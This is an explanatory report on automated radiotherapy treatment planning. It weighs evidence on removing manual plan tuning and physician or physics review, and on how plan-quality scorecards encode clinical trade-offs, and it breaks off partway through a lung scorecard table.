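# Human Review of Automated Radiotherapy Plans: When It Can Safely Be Removed

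## How a radiotherapy plan is made and who checks it

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often X-ray beams from a linear accelerator, a machine whose treatment head rotates around the patient on a heavy arm called the gantry. The radiation damages the DNA of the cells it passes through, including healthy ones, so it matters where the dose lands. Hospitals therefore prepare a treatment plan in advance, which contains the machine settings for the whole course and the calculated dose to each part of the body. According to *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025), the accelerator must be able to deliver the plan, and the plan must fit the physician's goals.

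A radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, decides what to treat and how much dose to give. A planner, usually a dosimetrist (a specialist in calculating dose) and sometimes a medical physicist, adjusts the planning software until the dose is acceptable. The oncologist then examines and approves the plan, a medical physicist checks it, and radiation therapists deliver it. Software can now do much of the planner's work unaided. This has led to two proposals that are easily confused: removing the person who adjusts the plan, and removing the person who approves it. What a hospital would lose in either case depends on what each person contributes between the planning scan and the first treatment. This section uses the example of a patient with a tumour in the right lung and cancer in the nearby lymph nodes.

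### Scan, contours and prescription

The oncologist first orders a planning CT scan, a step that departments call simulation. The order should include the patient's position, the device that holds the patient still, any earlier radiotherapy and any implanted device such as a pacemaker, according to *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), a minimum standard from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. For a lung tumour, the scan often has to record breathing too. Before scanning, the therapists confirm the patient's identity, the signed consent and the side of the body to be treated.

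The next step is contouring, which means outlining structures on each slice of the scan. The clinical target volume (CTV) is the tissue to be treated, made up of the visible tumour and a rim where cancer cells may have spread unseen. The planning target volume (PTV) adds a safety margin for movement and set-up error. *Four-dimensional computed tomography ventilation imaging-guided radiotherapy planning in different techniques* describes a lung protocol in which oncologists extend the visible tumour by 7–8 mm to get the CTV, adjust for breathing, and add another 5 mm to get the PTV. For a round tumour 4 cm across, these margins more than quadruple the volume before any allowance for breathing, and much of the added volume is healthy lung.

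The lungs, heart, oesophagus and spinal cord also need outlines because they are this patient's organs at risk, healthy organs near the target whose dose must stay low. Under the physicists' guideline, the oncologist alone is responsible for drawing the tumour volumes and writing the prescription. The oncologist may have the planner outline the PTV and the organs at risk from written instructions, but must approve every outline before approving the plan.

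The prescription for this patient is 60 gray in 30 daily treatments, or fractions, of 2 gray each. The gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed dose, is one joule of energy per kilogram (CGPM, 1975). The oncologist also supplies dose limits for the organs at risk. For a standard treatment, these can come from a protocol or a scorecard, which is a list of dose measures with points attached. An unusual case, such as a second course of radiation to the same region, needs limits written for that patient.

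### Reading the dose

Both the limits and the results take their form from the dose-volume histogram (DVH), a curve showing what share of a structure receives at least each dose. Suppose the finished lung plan yields these points on its two most important curves:

| Dose of at least | Share of the PTV | Share of the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Gy | 100% | 52% |
| 20 Gy | 100% | 27% |
| 40 Gy | 100% | 12% |
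| 57 Gy | 98% | 5% |
| 60 Gy | 96% | 3% |

The lung V20, the share of the lungs receiving at least 20 Gy, is 27%. For the target, planners usually read the table from volume to dose instead. D98%, the dose that at least 98% of the structure receives, is 57 Gy, or 95% of the prescription. Planners treat D98% as a near-minimum. The true minimum depends on a single calculation point and is therefore open to sampling error, which *Analysis of CyberKnife intracranial treatment plans using ICRU 91 dose reporting* gives as the reason for avoiding it.

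Whether a V20 of 27% is acceptable depends on the hospital or trial protocol. The ventilation-imaging protocol has a limit of 37%. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A longitudinal evaluation of improvements in treatment plan quality for lung cancer*, report that planners at a Beijing cancer hospital worked to 28%. A 2026 trial protocol for stage III disease, *Efficacy and safety of induction benmelstobart plus anlotinib and chemotherapy*, has a limit of 25%, which this plan would fail. Someone has to choose the limit, because the DVH doesn't provide one. The DVH also doesn't show where the dose falls short, so the 4% of the PTV that receives less than 60 Gy could be a thin shell at the edge or a cold spot in the middle of the tumour.

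### Tuning the plan

The planner now sets up the beams. Intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) varies the strength of the radiation across each beam, so the high-dose region can bend around a nearby organ. Volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT) is a form of IMRT in which the gantry rotates while the beam is on and thin metal leaves continually reshape the beam.

For right-sided lung tumours, the Beijing planners used two arcs, each covering a little over half a circle on the tumour's side, with machine settings specified every 4 degrees. The accelerator had 120 leaves, so one patient's plan needed about 12,000 leaf positions, far too many to set by hand. In older forward planning, as the American College of Radiology describes it, a dosimetrist could choose the number, shape and angle of the beams, look at the resulting dose and modify the beams directly. IMRT and VMAT use inverse planning,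 in which the planner enters the dose goals, each with a priority, and an optimiser searches for the machine settings that come closest to meeting them.

"Closest" has a precise meaning here. The optimiser minimises a sum of the form

F = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

where each P is the penalty for missing one goal and each w is the priority of that goal. Let the penalty be the square of the miss, and compare two candidate plans. Plan A misses the target-coverage goal by 1 percentage point and the lung goal by 3, for penalties of 1 and 9. Plan B misses coverage by 2 points and the lung goal by 1, for penalties of 4 and 1. With a priority of 10 on coverage and 1 on the lungs, A totals 19 and B totals 41, so A wins. Raise the lung priority to 5 and the totals become 55 and 45, and B wins. The patient and the goals are the same; only the weight has changed.

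These weights have no clinical meaning of their own, and no textbook lists the right ones for a given patient. According to *Prescription Value-Based Automatic Optimization of Importance Factors in Inverse Planning*, planners usually find them by manual trial and error. In this process, called tuning, the planner runs the optimiser, looks at the calculated dose, changes the goals or priorities and runs it again. Planners tune goals that the plan already meets as well as those it misses, because a met goal typically adds nothing to the sum, so the optimiser does not try to improve on it. If the limit for lung V20 is 28% and the first run gives 27%, the planner may enter 24% to see whether V20 can be lowered without reducing the dose to the tumour. The Beijing planners made the goals stricter in this way before each new run.

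The planning system uses physics to calculate the dose. It estimates the density of the tissue at each point from the CT scan, then computes how the beams deposit energy and scatter. Lung needs particular care because it is mostly air. The Beijing system calculated dose on a 4 mm grid with a method that accounts for how tissue density affects both direct and scattered radiation.

Sometimes no amount of tuning will meet all the goals, typically when the tumour lies against the organ the planner is trying to spare. Under the guideline, the planner then goes back to the oncologist to agree on a compromise and record it. Jafar and Jia describe ordinary practice as two loops, one between planner and software and another between planner and reviewers. The planner uses the reviewers' comments to revise the plan in the software.

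Xia, Liu and colleagues recorded a median of roughly an hour and four optimisations per plan for 40 lung VMAT plans made by nine planners. Planning takes longer for stereotactic treatment, which gives a few very large doses. *Fast generation of lung SBRT plans with a knowledge‐based planning model* gives an estimate of 180 minutes, give or take 30, for an experienced planner to build a complex lung plan by hand. The whole process takes much longer than the hands-on planning. In *Accurate method for evaluating the duration of the entire radiotherapy process*, chest and breast patients spent on average 4.7 working days in preparation for planning, 3.2 in planning and verification and 2.4 waiting for the first treatment, or about two weeks in total. Planners handle several patients at once and wait for physicians to finish contours, so faster planning, whether by a person or by software, shortens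 only part of the wait. At a proton therapy centre, where the beams and some of the checks differ, *An operational key performance indicator framework and reference data* attributes 42% of the time from scan to readiness to physicians, 41% to dosimetry and 17% to physics.

### The checks before and during treatment

Physician review is the oncologist's examination and approval of the finished plan. The oncologist looks at the DVH and at the dose on each slice of the scan, where a cold spot in the tumour would be visible. The oncologist mainly judges whether the coverage justifies the dose to this patient's lungs. Under the guideline, the oncologist is ultimately responsible for the quality of the accepted plan.

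Physics review covers different checks, with some overlap. The physicist confirms that the plan uses the right scan, that the dose matches the prescription, that the gantry will not hit the patient or the couch, and that any earlier radiation is included in the total dose. A second, independent dose calculation should agree with the planning system to within 5%. The physicist also checks that the dose figures are reasonable. The list is long because mistakes can happen at many steps. Lack, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning*, cite an estimate of about 270 steps from first consultation to treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

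Departments differ in the order of these reviews. In the department described in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, the oncologist approves the plan, a physicist then checks it, and the record system blocks treatment until both have signed. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* describes a department where colleagues go over the contours together before planning begins, and a physicist reviews the plan before the oncologist sees it. Even the minimum standard has exceptions. For an out-of-hours emergency at a hospital with no physicist on call, Xia, Sintay and colleagues allow an oncologist to do the initial plan check, with a physicist following on the next business day. A patient can therefore receive a first fraction when a physician has reviewed the plan but no physicist has.

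On the day of treatment, therapists deliberately repeat the comparison of the plan with the prescription, including the side of the body, the number of fractions and the signatures. They position the patient, take images on the couch and line them up with the planning scan. The oncologist is responsible for approving those images. A physicist or a delegate then reviews the treatment record at least once every five fractions, and the guideline recommends rechecking the plan itself at the first of these reviews.

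### Four places where a human acts

People therefore state the intent of a plan, tune it, review the finished version, and carry out checks at delivery. "No human in the loop" could mean that people are absent from any of these four steps, and the consequences differ greatly depending on which one.

Stating a plan's intent means setting the target outlines, the prescription and the dose limits. If no person did this, software would decide what counts as tumour and how much harm to the lungs is acceptable, and later reviewers would have no independent statement of purpose to check the plan against. Software already does part of this work. In *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) describe a workflow for breast cancer patients after mastectomy in which software outlines the targets and organs, sets up the beams and optimises the dose,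 with "no user intervention until the end", when a person is still involved.

Most claims of full automation concern tuning. *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* (2026), which presents a neural network for prostate VMAT, uses "fully automated" to mean producing the plan without an experienced planner. Jafar and Jia would also replace the planner with software, but leave final approval to the physician. Without a planner, a bad plan still has to pass two reviews, but the hospital loses the planner's own checks unless it assigns them to someone or something else. The guideline's checklist for planners includes confirming that the scan belongs to the patient, that the outlines are plausible and that the PTV contains no stray fragments.

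A department could remove either the physician review or the physics review of a finished plan and keep the other. Without physician review, nobody judges the trade-off for the particular patient, and the plan goes ahead based on limits that someone wrote earlier, perhaps for patients in general. Without physics review, the hospital relies on software to detect a wrong scan or a dose that does not match the prescription.

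At delivery, staff check the patient as well as the plan. A flawless plan can still be delivered to the wrong patient, or to a patient lying 2 cm out of position, and neither error would affect a score calculated from the planning scan.

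## Which human steps to remove: the arguments for and against

In May 2026, two medical physicists debated in *Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026) whether developers should design automated planning systems to minimise human intervention. Carlos Cardenas, of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, argued for doing so, and Joseph Harms, of Washington University in St. Louis, argued against it. Each cites a study that the two co-wrote.

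Neither Cardenas nor Harms wants software to treat patients unsupervised. Cardenas would have people keep setting the prescription and dose limits, and clinical teams keep approving the finished plans. He wants to remove the manual tuning of each patient's plan, with planners stepping in only for exceptions. Harms expects any reader to agree that unsupervised planning is undesirable. They are therefore arguing about tuning, and a hospital that accepted all of Cardenas's arguments would still have someone approve each plan. When patients in these studies received automated plans, clinicians had approved the plans first, so good results can support removing manual tuning but not removing approval.

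### Differences between planners

Cardenas begins by noting that plan quality depends on who makes the plan, as Nelms and colleagues had shown across institutions in 2012. His main evidence that software can narrow these differences is a study from a cancer centre in Padua, *Reducing inter- and intra-planner variability in radiotherapy plan output* (Scaggion, Fusella and colleagues, 2018). It tested RapidPlan, a commercial knowledge-based planning tool that learns from past plans which DVH is achievable for a given anatomy and sets the optimisation goals for a new patient accordingly.

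The Padua group trained the tool on 70 prostate plans. Seven planners then planned the same 15 patients twice, first by hand and later with the tool. Six had made 100 to 700 VMAT plans, and the seventh was a student who had never made one. The researchers scored each plan, as a percentage of the maximum score, on target coverage and on the dose to the rectum, bladder and hip joints. For each patient they measured the spread between planners as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. The average range fell from 8.32 points to 4.73, a 43% drop that the paper's abstract and Cardenas both round up to "approximately halved". The median score rose for 14 of the 15 patients, and the less experienced planners gained most.

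Planners tuned the plans in both rounds, however. With the tool, they could change the goals it had set but could not delete them or draw the artificial structures that planners use to steer the dose. Scaggion and colleagues therefore compared free tuning with restricted tuning and did not test untuned plans. Because the manual round always came first, practice may also explain some of the improvement. *Inter-planner variation in treatment-plan quality* (Kubo, Monzen and colleagues, 2019) gives Cardenas better support on this point. Nine planners made 90 plans with RapidPlan. They could run the optimiser only once and change only the priorities, yet the beginners' plans still varied widely. Letting planners change even one setting seems to be enough to bring the variation back.

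Harms accepts that planners vary and that software narrows the range, but he denies that this requires a system built to keep planners out. He thinks automated planning should "raise the floor for plan quality, not set the ceiling". A tool that produced the same mediocre plan for everyone would eliminate the variation completely. The Padua tool improved many plans, but not all. In 11% of cases, the assisted plan spared both the rectum and the bladder less well than the same planner's manual plan. In a simulated year of ordinary practice, a new patient had a 75% chance of getting a better overall plan with the tool, so about one patient in four would have got an equal or worse one.

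### Time, staff and delay

Another argument for removing human steps is speed. Cardenas cites a 2018 study in which Vanderstraeten and colleagues compared manual and automated planning for 56 patients having stereotactic lung treatment. Automation cut the average optimisation time by 77.3% while preserving target coverage, and more than three quarters of the automated plans were clinically acceptable without fine-tuning.

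Optimisation takes up only a small part of the two weeks or so between scan and first treatment. *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* (van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2026), a study from Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, estimates the time saved by automating more of the process. The current workflow for a breast patient takes an estimated 85 minutes of active work and 37 working hours of waiting between steps. If software had drawn the outlines and made the plans for 101 past patients, and people had stepped in only when a plan missed a goal, the average saving would have been 45 minutes of work and 12 hours of waiting. These figures rest on estimates by daily users, but they make sense because oncologists, planners and physicists work in series and each handover adds delay.

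Cardenas cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Hanna and colleagues, covering 34 studies and 1,272,681 patients, to link speed to survival. For head and neck cancer, each four-week delay in curative radiotherapy was associated with a 9% higher risk of death (a hazard ratio of 1.09). Planning software can't save four weeks where the whole preparation takes two. If the risk grows steadily with time and automation saves two days, the hazard ratio for those two days is 1.09 raised to the power 2/28, or about 1.006. A 0.6% difference in relative risk is worth having across a health service, but it is much smaller than 9%. The benefit would be larger in a department where plans queue for weeks because there are too few dosimetrists.

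Some departments probably have such queues. Cardenas cites a 2022 survey that found 11.4% of American dosimetry posts and 10.7% of radiation therapy posts unfilled. Automated tuning relieves only the dosimetry shortage. A clinic short of therapists would get its plans sooner, but its patients would wait just as long. Cardenas concedes that automation will not fix every cause of delay. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI Radiotherapy Planning* (2026) adds infrastructure gaps and payment incentives to the causes it will not fix.

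Harms doesn't dispute the time savings, but he replies that hospitals can have them without removing the planner. A Japanese study of head and neck cancer supports him. Tomori, Narazaki and Tasaka (2026), in *AI‐assisted VMAT planning incorporating deep learning‐based dose prediction*, cut planning time from about two hours to 30 minutes, with a planner still setting up each case and correcting the result where necessary.

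### What planners learn by tuning

Harms argues that planners who never work with a system do not learn how it fails, so when it produces a bad plan, they can't repair it and throw it away. He cites a survey finding that 62% of dosimetrists thought automated plans were hard to modify and therefore less useful. Cardenas cites the same figure in his rebuttal but argues that if planners often need to modify the plans, the software is not good enough and developers should improve its first attempt.

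The survey does not settle which of them is right. For *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation*, Petragallo, Bardach and colleagues (2022) contacted 171 dosimetrists in California between August 2020 and April 2021, and 34 completed the questionnaire. The 62% is 21 of those 34 people, and they were describing tools that are now more than five years old. Many respondents also had a personal stake in keeping the work, since 20 said they enjoyed optimising plans and did not want to give it up, and 21 worried about the job market. But 25 said they would want to use automated planning if it worked well, which suggests they were not simply resisting it.

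Nineteen of the 34 thought that routine automation could erode planning skills. This is an opinion, but Cardenas's design gives some reason to share it. If planners handle only the exceptions, they must plan the most difficult cases with less practice. He proposes training staff on known failure modes and monitoring the system as it changes. This training covers only failures that someone has already found. Harms expects planners who use the system every day to notice new ones sooner, for instance when its plans begin to differ systematically from what they expect.

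Harms also worries that responsibility will blur. Since hospitals adopted automatic contouring, he writes, it has become easy for staff to blame the algorithm for a mistake. He believes that people look harder at a plan when they have to work on it than when they only review it. Cardenas replies that clinicians still approve every plan, so they remain accountable. Their accountability doesn't ensure that they review plans properly, however, and neither debater cites measurements of this. Cardenas also co-authored *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?* (Callens, Malone and colleagues, 2024), which drew on aviation and listed complacency and overreliance among the common dangers of automated planning.

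### Patients who need a different trade-off

Harms gives the example of a lung cancer patient with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. For this patient, sparing the lungs may matter more than sparing other organs. A planner can adjust the priorities to reflect this, but Harms thinks it may be difficult or impractical to get such information into a system designed to run without a planner.

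In this example, nothing in the finished plan would look wrong. The lung plan in the previous section had a V20 of 27%, within the Beijing hospital's limit of 28%, so an automatic check that looked only at dose limits would not flag it even if the patient had diseased lungs. Cardenas's exceptions depend on such flags. Somebody who knows the patient therefore has to intervene, but it need not be a planner. The oncologist could write a stricter lung limit before planning starts, and software could then search for the lowest achievable lung dose, as a planner would. Jafar and Jia propose letting the physician give feedback to the planning software in conversation, without a planner in between. But if the oncologist forgets to mention the lung disease, there is no planner who might ask about it.

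Unusual anatomy is a separate problem. Tomori and colleagues made 12 automated plans for 11 head and neck patients, some with bulky tumours and one whose tumour had ruptured. In three plans, including the one for the ruptured tumour, the maximum dose was 120% to 124% of the prescription, above the hospital's limit of 115%. Planners lowered it to about 110% by changing the optimisation goals. Tomori and colleagues conclude that human intervention remains indispensable in such cases. Their results don't quite require that conclusion, because software can detect a dose above 115% and could presumably apply the single set of revised goals that the paper lists for the correction.

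Another result weakens the case for full automation. The hospital's policy was to protect the salivary gland on the side away from the tumour. The automated plans gave that gland an average of 20.2 Gy, compared with 16.8 Gy in the experienced planner's versions, but gave the gland on the tumour's side less than the planner's versions did. This was not the trade-off the department wanted, but planners didn't correct it because they intervened only for hot spots.

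### The breast study that both sides cite

Harms's most relevant evidence is a study from his previous hospital. He reports that RapidPlan alone matched manual planning, and that RapidPlan with planners intervening during optimisation beat manual planning overall. Cardenas, who co-wrote the study, does not address this result in his rebuttal. The debate doesn't give the size of the gain, which matters because planners can change a plan without helping the patient.

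Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a clinically introduced deep learning model for radiotherapy treatment planning*, looked at exactly this. They followed the first 50 patients at Catharina Hospital whose planners used a new model for radiotherapy to the left breast. The model predicted the dose at each point in the scan, and the planning system then searched for machine settings that would come close to it. Afterwards planners could adjust the plan as they saw fit, whether or not it already met the hospital's goals. The 50 cases ended as follows:

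| Automated plan | What the planner did | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Met all goals | Used it unchanged | 24 |
| Met all goals | Adjusted it anyway | 13 |
| Missed a goal | Made small adjustments, after which it met all goals | 6 |
| Missed a goal | Made adjustments, but the heart dose stayed too high | 1 |
| Missed a goal | Made a new plan by hand | 6 |

Without manual tuning, 37 plans (74%) met every goal, and small edits raised the number to 43 (86%). Planners also edited 13 (35%) of the 37 plans that had already passed. A planner had worked on all the plans before the final optimisation, choosing the beam energy, aligning the beam edges and pulling some of the leaves back from the skin by about 4 cm.

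Cardenas sees the 74% as evidence that his design works and that people are needed only for the remainder. He sees the 13 unnecessary edits as a source of variation and rework. Harms credits the planners with the rise to 86% and sees the 13 edits as a sign of qualitative judgement that dose figures don't capture. The dose changes from those edits were small, which supports Cardenas. The edits lowered the near-maximum dose in the target by an average of 0.3 Gy, when it had already met its goal, and changed the mean heart and lung doses by no more than 0.02 Gy. Bakx and colleagues judged the edits clinically irrelevant and recommended educating planners about them. Harms could still be right that the planners saw something worth correcting, because no clinician compared the two versions blind.

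The failed plans are compatible with either position. A hospital would want to predict which plans will fail, but here it could have predicted only some. Planners used a higher beam energy for larger breasts, and none of the five patients who needed it got an automated plan that passed without tuning. A department could send such patients straight to a planner. The other eight failures were among the 45 patients treated at the ordinary energy. These eight also tended to have larger target volumes, with a median of 1,155 cm³ against 774 cm³ for the patients whose plans passed, but the two ranges overlapped widely, so size alone would not have identified them.

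The study can't show how often a plan meets every goal and is still wrong, because it counted such plans as successes. Physicians rejected none of the automated plans that met the goals, but they judged at most 37 of these, and zero rejections in 37 is statistically compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 8%. The study also doesn't support Harms's claim that it is one of several in which physicians' preference for automated plans fell between testing and clinical use. The share of acceptable plans did fall, from 90–95% in earlier tests, but Bakx and colleagues attribute this to stricter goals for the target dose, whereas in McIntosh and colleagues' prostate study they suspect that physicians' attitudes to AI changed.

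When van Acht and colleagues ran a newer version of the model at the same hospital, the share of untuned plans that met all six goals fell from 74% to 59%, because the new version tended to give the target a higher dose. In *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning*, the model's initial settings also led to fewer acceptable plans than ordinary planning at four hospitals, until the researchers adjusted the settings using patient data from all four. It seems that someone still has to tune the model, but they can do it once for many patients and then again whenever the software changes.

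The newer Eindhoven study also suggests that staff do more good by correcting the target outline than by tuning the dose. The plans patients received, after staff had corrected the outlines and tuned the dose, met all the goals in 88% of cases. Yet the tuning made almost no difference to the estimated chance of controlling the tumour or the estimated risk of harm. Correcting the target outline made a large difference for some patients. When the software planned from its own uncorrected outlines, the estimated chance of tumour control fell below 95% in 23% of patients. Replacing the software's target outline with an oncologist's brought all of them above that level, even without tuning. These estimates come from dose-response models rather than patients' outcomes, and the models assume that tumour cells are spread evenly through the breast. Still, they suggest that a department could drop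 most of its tuning but would be unwise to stop checking the software's target outlines.

### The case for removing approval

Some people go further than Cardenas. In October 2023, 31 participants discussed fully automated planning at a workshop in Turin held by ESTRO, the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology. Some of them demonstrated software that went from scan to deliverable plan with almost no human input. The participants then discussed whether a human should supervise midway through the process, only at the end, or not at all. At first they hesitated even to leave supervision until the end. By the second evening, some had concluded that "human intervention only makes things worse". In their risk exercise, the most severe mistake had been a person starting the wrong automation protocol.

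That example is weak support for removing approval, since a person who approves the plan might notice that the protocol was wrong. Callens and colleagues, the working group that came out of the workshop, concluded instead that automation needs human oversight and that human judgement is irreplaceable in complex cases.

A stronger case for removing review starts from Cardenas's own premise that variation between people is a defect, because reviewers vary too. Cardenas cites work by Gronberg and colleagues in which three physicians marked organs whose dose they wanted improved, and 83% of the marked organs were marked by only one of them. Whether a plan goes back for changes may therefore depend on who reviews it. Reviewers also change little when the software is good. ecancer reports a trial of automated planning in 242 consecutive patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which arises behind the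 nose. Of the 237 patients who completed the process, a senior oncologist approved the plans of 225 without any manual editing. On these figures, a senior doctor reviews every plan but alters only one in 20.

But approval might be worth keeping for those 12 plans alone. Before removing it, a hospital would need to know how harmful the plans would have been and whether an automatic check would have stopped them. Disagreement about organ doses is also a poor guide to how reviewers handle gross errors. Three physicians who disagree about the dose to a salivary gland might all notice that a plan treats the wrong side of the neck.

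The argument for removing human approval is strongest where nobody is available to give it, because the alternative to an unapproved plan may be no treatment. More than 90% of people in low-income countries lack access to radiotherapy, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access*. An older forecast, cited in *Automatic detection of graticule isocenter and scale from kV and MV images*, was that low- and middle-income countries would be short of around 12,000 radiation oncologists and 10,000 medical physicists by 2020.

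Suppose a clinic has machine time for 1,000 patients a year, but its only oncologist can approve 700 plans. If every plan needs approval, the clinic must turn away 300 patients whom it could treat using plans checked only by software. If one in 100 of those plans contained a serious error, three patients would be harmed and 297 would get sound treatment. Even if each error did ten times as much harm as a sound treatment does good, treating the 300 would do far more good than harm. At that ratio, it would do more harm than good only if more than one plan in 11 contained a serious error.

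The calculation covers only patients who would otherwise go untreated, so it does not justify removing approval for the other 700. It also assumes that approval limits how many patients the clinic can treat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Radiotherapy Gap* (Mejia, Jacomina and colleagues, 2026) lists shortages of treatment machines, nurses and therapists as well as oncologists and physicists. Where a shortage of machines sets the limit, removing approval does not allow the clinic to treat more patients.

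In a clinic with no oncologist, software would also have to decide whether to treat, write the prescription and outline the tumour, and the target outlines needed correcting in Eindhoven. The assumed error rate of one in 100 is based on errors being independent, but a wrong setting in planning software can affect every patient until someone notices, and this clinic would have nobody checking the plans.

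Developers who build for these settings have mostly automated the planner's work. A Ugandan study, *Feasibility and impact of knowledge-based automated radiotherapy treatment planning*, ran RapidPlan once per patient with no adjustment, so that staff with little VMAT experience could use it. The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, returns a finished plan to the clinic (MD Anderson, *Radiation Planning Assistant*, 2024). Clinic staff then recalculate the dose, review the plan and make any edits before using it.

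Remote approval would be another way to help a clinic without a specialist, because a plan is a set of files that an oncologist in another city can examine. It would also meet the standard in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, which holds that a patient or clinician must always be able to have a person review the software's output before it takes effect. Review on request is a weaker safeguard than approval of every plan, especially in radiotherapy, where a patient can't see a cold spot in the dose and so has no reason to object. Having a remote oncologist examine every plan would catch such errors without relying on the patient to object, but it would add some delay. The case for treating without approval would then apply only to clinics that couldn't get remote help in time.

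## Writing a quality scorecard and testing it against clinicians

Software that tunes a plan without a planner must be able to calculate which of two plans is better. A scorecard converts a list of dose measures into points and adds them up, so a computer can rank plans by their totals. But it also fixes in advance trade-offs that planners and oncologists used to settle patient by patient. Before a hospital lets the score replace any of that judgement, someone has to check which trade-offs it contains, what it leaves out and how often clinicians would agree with its ranking.

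### The Plan Quality Metric

*Variation in external beam treatment plan quality* (Nelms, Robinson and colleagues, 2012) compared human planners using a method that many later scorecards follow. Nelms and colleagues wrote a scoring system for a prostate plan, the Plan Quality Metric, whose 14 measures expressed the goals of a hypothetical "virtual physician". They then gave planners the exact scoring rules, a CT scan and a finished set of outlines, and asked each to make the best plan they could on their own planning system. They received 140 datasets and analysed 125 plans.

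The scores varied widely, although everyone had the same patient and knew how the plans would be scored. They didn't differ significantly by planning system, technique (fixed beams or arcs), or the planner's education or certification, and they barely correlated with years of experience or confidence. Nelms and colleagues attributed the variation to general "planner skill", which is a label for whatever the measured factors didn't explain. Still, the study shows that clear goals don't guarantee a good plan. Many planners missed points that others earned, so software that searches more thoroughly could help.

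Writing a scorecard takes four steps: choosing the measures, giving each a rule that turns its value into points, weighting the measures against each other, and adding up the points. *Initial evaluation of automated treatment planning software* (Gintz, Latifi and colleagues, 2016) gives a full example for head and neck cancer at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. One measure is the mean dose to a parotid gland, which makes saliva. A plan gets 15 points if that dose is 15 Gy or less, 10 points at 26 Gy, 5 points at 39 Gy and nothing above that. The rule is piecewise linear, meaning that straight lines join these values, so a mean dose of 20.5 Gy, halfway between 15 and 26, gets 12.5 points. Other measures give all their points on one side of a threshold and none on the other.

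The parotid doses come from a published curve of the risk that saliva flow will fall below a quarter of its original level after a year. The risk is about 5% at 15 Gy, 25% at 26 Gy and up to 50% at 39 Gy, so each loss of 5 points corresponds to a rise in risk of 20 to 25 percentage points. Outcome data can therefore determine the shape of a rule, but not how much saliva matters compared with tumour control. The Moffitt scorecard allows 25 points for covering the main target and 15 for the parotid dose, on the grounds that curing the cancer matters more and that other glands also make saliva. Gintz and colleagues concede that such weights are unavoidably subjective.

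The department's weights determined the result of the experiment, which compared an experienced dosimetrist's plans for ten patients with plans from commercial automated software. The dosimetrist's plans averaged 65.2% of the maximum score and the best set of automated plans 59.9%. Yet the automated plans gave less dose to the brainstem, spinal cord and parotids (for the parotids, an average of 23.7 Gy against 26.7 Gy). They scored lower mainly because the department put a high value on an even dose in the target. A plan got 20 points if its hottest point was 73.5 Gy but none if it was 74.9 Gy, and those 20 points were more than it could gain from one parotid gland. Nine of the ten automated plans would have complied with a national trial protocol that allows larger hot spots, and a department content with that protocol might well have preferred them.

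### Scorecards for different clinical aims

No set of weights suits every patient, so one solution is to publish several scorecards and state the aim of each. Anthony Magliari and colleagues at Varian, which makes RapidPlan, have done this and supply a RapidPlan model tuned to each scorecard. *Dosimetric scorecards express precise clinical intent* (Rayn, Magliari and colleagues, 2024) compares three scorecards for treating the whole brain while sparing the hippocampi, two small structures needed for memory. The oldest prioritizes the hippocampi and accepts full dose to about 95% of the target. The two newer ones set the goal at 98–99%, because some patients have metastases in or near the hippocampi that a sparing plan might underdose.

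The group tested the models on five patients who were not in the training data. At a prescription of 30 Gy, the oldest model and the newer "moderate sparing" model gave these averages:

| Measure | Maximum-sparing model | Moderate-sparing model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain target receiving 30 Gy | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| Mean dose to the hippocampi | 7.6 Gy | 11.0 Gy |
| Score on the maximum-sparing scorecard | 93.3% | 80.7% |
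| Score on the moderate-sparing scorecard | 78.6% | 86.0% |

As expected, each model outscores the others on the scorecard it was tuned to, so choosing the scorecard is a clinical decision. If a patient has a metastasis beside a hippocampus and someone selects the maximum-sparing scorecard, the software can return a plan that scores 93% but underdoses the metastasis.

A scorecard's aim is also hard to infer from its weights. The maximum-sparing scorecard allots 36.5 of its 142 points, or 26%, to the hippocampi. The moderate version allots them 45 of 158.5, or 28%, even though its plans spare them less. Much of the clinical aim depends on the scoring rules, particularly the doses at which a plan starts to earn points and at which it earns the maximum. A physician who approves a scorecard needs to see these doses as well as the weights.

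Rayn and colleagues give zero points for a protocol violation and often set the maximum out of reach, so that the score can still distinguish between very good plans. By contrast, three plans in a 2014 lung cancer planning competition reached the maximum of 150 points, according to Varian, so the score could not rank them.

However, it is hard to set a pass mark when the maximum score is unattainable. The dosimetrist's plans at Moffitt had all been used to treat patients, yet their scores ranged from 46% to 78%. A low score can mean a poor plan or a tumour in an awkward place. *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans* (2025) addresses this by converting the score to a percentile among earlier plans for the same protocol. This shows whether a score is unusual, but a mediocre plan can still reach a high percentile if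 the patient's anatomy is easy. Dose-prediction checks such as those of Gronberg and colleagues go further by estimating what is achievable for the individual patient.

### An 18-item lung scorecard

For the lung patient of the first section, a real scorecard looks like the one in Gao, Diallo and colleagues (2025), in *Automating RT Planning at Scale*. This group, mostly from Siemens Healthineers and its subsidiary Varian, built software that makes thousands of plans for training AI models and revises each plan against a scorecard. Their lung scorecard assumes a prescription of 60 Gy and has 18 items:

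| Structure | Measures |
|---|---|
| PTV | Share receiving 60 Gy; share receiving 57 Gy; share receiving 54 Gy; dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³; minimum dose to 99.5% of the volume |
| CTV | Share receiving 60 Gy |
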